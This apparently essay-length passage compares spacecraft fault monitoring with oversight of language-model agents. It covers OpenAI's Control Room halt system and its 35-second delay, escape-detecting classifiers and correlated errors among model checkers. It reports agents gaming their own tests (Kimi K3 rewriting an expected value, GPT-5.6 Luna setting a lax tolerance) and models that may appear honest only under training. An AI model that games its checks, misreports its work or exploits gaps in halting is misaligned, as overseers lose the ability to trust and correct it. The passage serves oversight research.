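Both companies have also strengthened their automatic controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks flagged tool calls before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, lists wider monitoring of models' chains of thought among its safeguards.

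### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it tracks every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), describes the steps:

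1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

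The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which can be slightly out of date. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more in that time. The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order, so any time spent noticing the problem adds to the delay. OpenAI aims to make the halt immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software "fails closed", meaning it refuses all requests until the service returns. This prevents a model from disabling Control Room to escape control, but a fault in Control Room can interrupt every job that depends on it. According to 凤凰网, the system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. Customer products have separate arrangements.

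### What a halted agent leaves behind

Stopping a model's output does not undo the work it has started. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If the agent stops after 400 records, neither database is complete, and any program that relies on having all the customers in one place will fail.

Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent had moved the records in one transaction, the halt would have left the old database intact. But a transaction cannot take back an email or a payment. Canale and Soulis could return to an earlier moment because their shop was a simulation.

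Programs that an agent has started may also keep running after the agent stops. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, an agent called Ash started two endless background programs, and blocking further model output to Ash would not by itself have stopped them. The harness therefore needs its own list of the programs and subagents an agent has started, so that it can stop them too.

Whether an agent should get a few more steps before it stops depends on why someone is stopping it. If it has reached its spending limit, letting it finish the current record and note what remains is useful and costs little. If a monitor has flagged it for possibly evading its restrictions, it could use those steps to do more harm, and the overseer has reason to doubt its closing note. The overseer then needs to work out from the harness's log which operations began and never finished.

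Developers can find many of these problems by halting an agent at different points in a test and inspecting the state it leaves behind. A simulated abort before the flight would have exposed the command missing from NEAR's script.

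## Where spacecraft and language-model agents differ as reporters

Deliberately halting an agent to see what it leaves behind is the kind of test spacecraft engineers run before launch. AI safety researchers disagree about how many other spacecraft engineering practices they can use.

### The argument over high-reliability engineering

In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. He called rejecting those practices wholesale one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made. In 2022, he called for a written specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, that would state how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

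Byrnes (2026) answered him on the forum LessWrong in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI that could do the work of a highly capable person. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who once worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe. By his account, such engineers know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They can predict its performance from the properties of its parts, and they design tests that produce many measurements to compare with the predictions. A measurement that differs slightly from the prediction can reveal a gap in their understanding, even when the device passes the test.

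Byrnes argues that this method fails at the first step for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because nobody can write down in advance what it should do. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business because none existed. Byrnes doubts that a long list of prohibitions would help either, because a capable system could find loopholes in the list unless it reliably followed the list's intent, in which case it would hardly need the list.

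He still considers such engineering the minimum for any system that has to work the first time in a new situation, but admits that he does not know how to apply it to AGI. He and Achiam disagree mainly about whether anyone understands these systems well enough for a specification to be useful.

A commenter on the essay suggested starting with high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their current models and extend them as the models improve.

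Reporting is a much narrower job than running a company. An overseer who cannot foresee what an agent will invent can still require an accurate list of the files it deleted. Byrnes's objection still applies to the accuracy of that list, because an agent that reports correctly in tests may report incorrectly in unfamiliar work.

### Setting limits for an open task

Byrnes describes a sensor that had to output one quantity at fixed intervals, within stated limits for noise and drift. Spacecraft monitors depend on such descriptions of correct behavior, which can be wrong, as NEAR's acceleration limit was. Most of what a language-model agent does has no such description.

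One alternative is to describe what must not happen. A commenter recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, who studies how to prevent industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods specify each unwanted outcome and the conditions in which events outside the system's control could cause it. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, the device should not be outside in a thunderstorm. For an agent, the unwanted outcome might be a leak of customer data, and the dangerous condition would be having access to the data while connected to the internet. The harness can detect that condition without any assessment of the agent's intentions.

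Another commenter, Troynikov, proposed limiting quantities that engineers can measure, such as computing power and electricity, and installing a simple switch that cuts power to the data centre. Engineers can make such a switch reliable even if they can't predict the AI's behaviour.

Fixed limits remain useful, but they do not show whether the work is good, because an agent can stay within its budget, avoid every forbidden condition and still answer the wrong question. The Deep Space 1 team needed a prediction of what should happen and when to notice that the Remote Agent had stalled. A spacecraft team can prepare many of its predictions before launch, but the overseer of a software agent needs new ones for each task, such as a plan that states the expected result of each step. If the agent drafts the plan, the overseer has to check it against the original request, because the same misunderstanding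 could appear in both the plan and the work.

### Reports shaped by training

A trained model's report can depend on what its readers would like to read, because training favours whatever the grader rewarded. A broken thermometer on a spacecraft may stick, drift or give noisy readings, but its error does not depend on what the engineers would like to read.

Repeating a measurement is therefore less useful for a language model's self-reports. Averaging 100 sensor readings cuts the typical error to a tenth if the errors are random and independent, but if a model's reports lean towards good news, their average will too. A persistence filter has the same weakness when the readings are self-reports.

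Testing before deployment also proves less about a model than about a spacecraft's sensor. A sensor that works on the ground should work in flight unless something damages it or the conditions are outside its design. A model might report honestly only when it expects someone to score the report. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) reviewed seven AI safety techniques and judged that six could fail because a system learned the wrong lesson from its safety training, such as to appear honest only during training. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

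An agent may also change the standard for its own work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents that wrote engineering simulations and then tested them. In one task, the model Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. In another, GPT-5.6 Luna set an error tolerance larger than the movement the program was supposed to calculate, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

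Overseers can check an agent's report against the harness's log, much as engineers check a spacecraft reading against a second instrument, because nobody trains the log to score well with a grader. But they have to keep checking a sample of reports after deployment, preferably without the agent knowing which ones. They also need to keep the expected results where the agent cannot edit them.

### When a checker shares the agent's mistakes

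Spacecraft designers try to keep a monitor from being affected by the fault it is meant to detect. This does not always work, and Spirit's spare copies of its software all failed in the same way. But designers can often choose instruments that fail for different physical reasons. A model that checks its own work relies on the same training for both the work and the check, and sometimes repeats the same misreading of the task. In another of the engineering simulations, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property, then used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests.

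Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. If they miss the same ones, both will miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

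Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation for 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. Using probes to read the models' judgments, they found an average of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. For copies of one model, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 in forecasting questions. These were different tasks, but the formula shows what such correlations would mean for the two checkers:

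| Correlation | Faults missed by both checkers |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% |
| 0.68 (copies of one model) | 7.1% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% |

The choice of model family mattered less in practice than this table suggests. Same-family and cross-family pairs both accepted roughly 9% of the false claims, because each model's own error rate mattered about as much as the correlation. An accurate checker from the same family may therefore be better than a weaker one from another. Probes made fewer shared errors than the models' written answers only because they were more accurate, not because their errors overlapped less.

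Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### How much extra checkers add

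Adding checkers brings rapidly diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

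Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so errors may become more alike as models improve.

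Human programmers share errors too. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions failed on the same test cases far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had received.

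Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 to 131 when three of the programs voted on each answer. But in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting achieved less than half of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

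These studies compare separate models or programs, but an agent that reviews its own answer may be even less independent. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six models on questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. Having the models solve the problem again without seeing their first answer did not help much, because they repeated the same error in 79% of cases. They did better when the check depended on a specific visual detail that could prove the answer wrong.

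Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that worked through a command line, where they could run real tests. The agents almost always checked their work, but caught only 61% of wrong solutions. Checks that found an error were correct 93% of the time, but checks that found none were correct only 52% of the time.

The gap between those last two figures depends heavily on how often the agents succeed. The published rates imply that about three in ten first solutions were correct. If nine in ten had been correct and the checks had worked equally well, a clean result would have been right about 95% of the time and a reported error about 41% of the time. An overseer therefore needs to know the agent's usual success rate to decide how much to trust either result.

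A different reviewer can find additional errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test in which 150 errors were planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

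Given these results, the spacecraft practice that applies best to agents is checking with a different kind of instrument. For an agent, this could be a test that someone else wrote, a database query or a look in the mailbox. Designers who use several model-based checkers need to measure how often the checkers make the same errors on the kind of work the agents will do. They should not multiply the checkers' error rates as if the errors were independent.

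### One spacecraft and thousands of agents

A spacecraft usually has its own team, while one person may oversee thousands of agents. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent jobs a day, and its monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of them. At ten minutes each, the 100 false alarms would take a person almost 17 hours to investigate. Grading alarms by urgency, as Deep Space 1 did, becomes more important with so many jobs.

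The overseer also has to look for patterns across agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on that model. If an update makes 300 agents fail at the same step, a monitor that treats each failure separately will raise 300 alarms for one fault. Grouping alarms by model version, tool and step would reveal the common cause much sooner.

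Large numbers also make rare faults easier to find. A fault in one job out of 1,000 would appear about ten times a day in this company, whereas the Remote Agent team ran its program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the deadlock. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) lists investigating near misses among the core tasks of reliability engineering. NEAR's engineers had one near miss to learn from before the failed burn, but a company with thousands of similar agents could collect many.

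A commenter on Byrnes's essay saw another advantage. If 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre behave well, developers might use them to catch the rest, much as institutions cope with unreliable people. This works only if the systems fail at different times, but copies of one model often fail together.

Both kinds of agent need people to maintain them. The computer scientist Dietterich, summarising Leveson's work, writes that an organisation must keep a system safe after deployment by detecting and diagnosing anomalies and updating the design. The biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and turnover among the people who do this. The Lewis satellite, which had a single crew of controllers, is an example.

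### Replaying, copying and pausing an agent

Software agents also have advantages that no distant spacecraft has. NEAR's investigators could not fully reproduce what had happened, even after months of simulations, but Luo and colleagues could reconstruct many of their agents' runs by starting a fresh copy of the environment and repeating the agent's recorded commands up to its first complete solution. They then ran the official test, which showed whether the solution had been correct when the agent began checking it.

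Runs that could not be reconstructed faithfully had to be excluded. A replay may differ from the original if a web page has changed, and repeating a command that sends an email would send the email again. If the model is run again instead of its recorded commands being repeated, it may choose other actions. An overseer who wants a faithful replay therefore needs the original tool results as well as the instructions.

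Developers can also give the same task to several copies of an agent. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how this can help a model check its own work. When the attempts disagree, the checker can look up a source or repeat a calculation to test the disputed claim. But if all the attempts share a mistake, nothing may prompt a check, so agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

The Deep Space 1 team had a duplicate of the onboard planner, but the duplicate's list of asteroids differed from the one on the probe. Developers can avoid this kind of mismatch by copying a software agent together with its files.

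A developer can pause an agent to give people time to read its log and think. The paused agent uses up nothing, although deadlines still pass and any half-finished changes remain in other systems. The Lewis satellite, by contrast, kept spinning and draining its battery while its ground crew rested.

Developers with access to the model can also take new measurements of a run after it has ended. If they saved the text the model received and produced, they can pass it through the same model again, recover the activations almost exactly, and apply a probe that did not exist during the run. Spacecraft engineers can reanalyse old telemetry, but they cannot recover measurements the spacecraft had no sensor to take.
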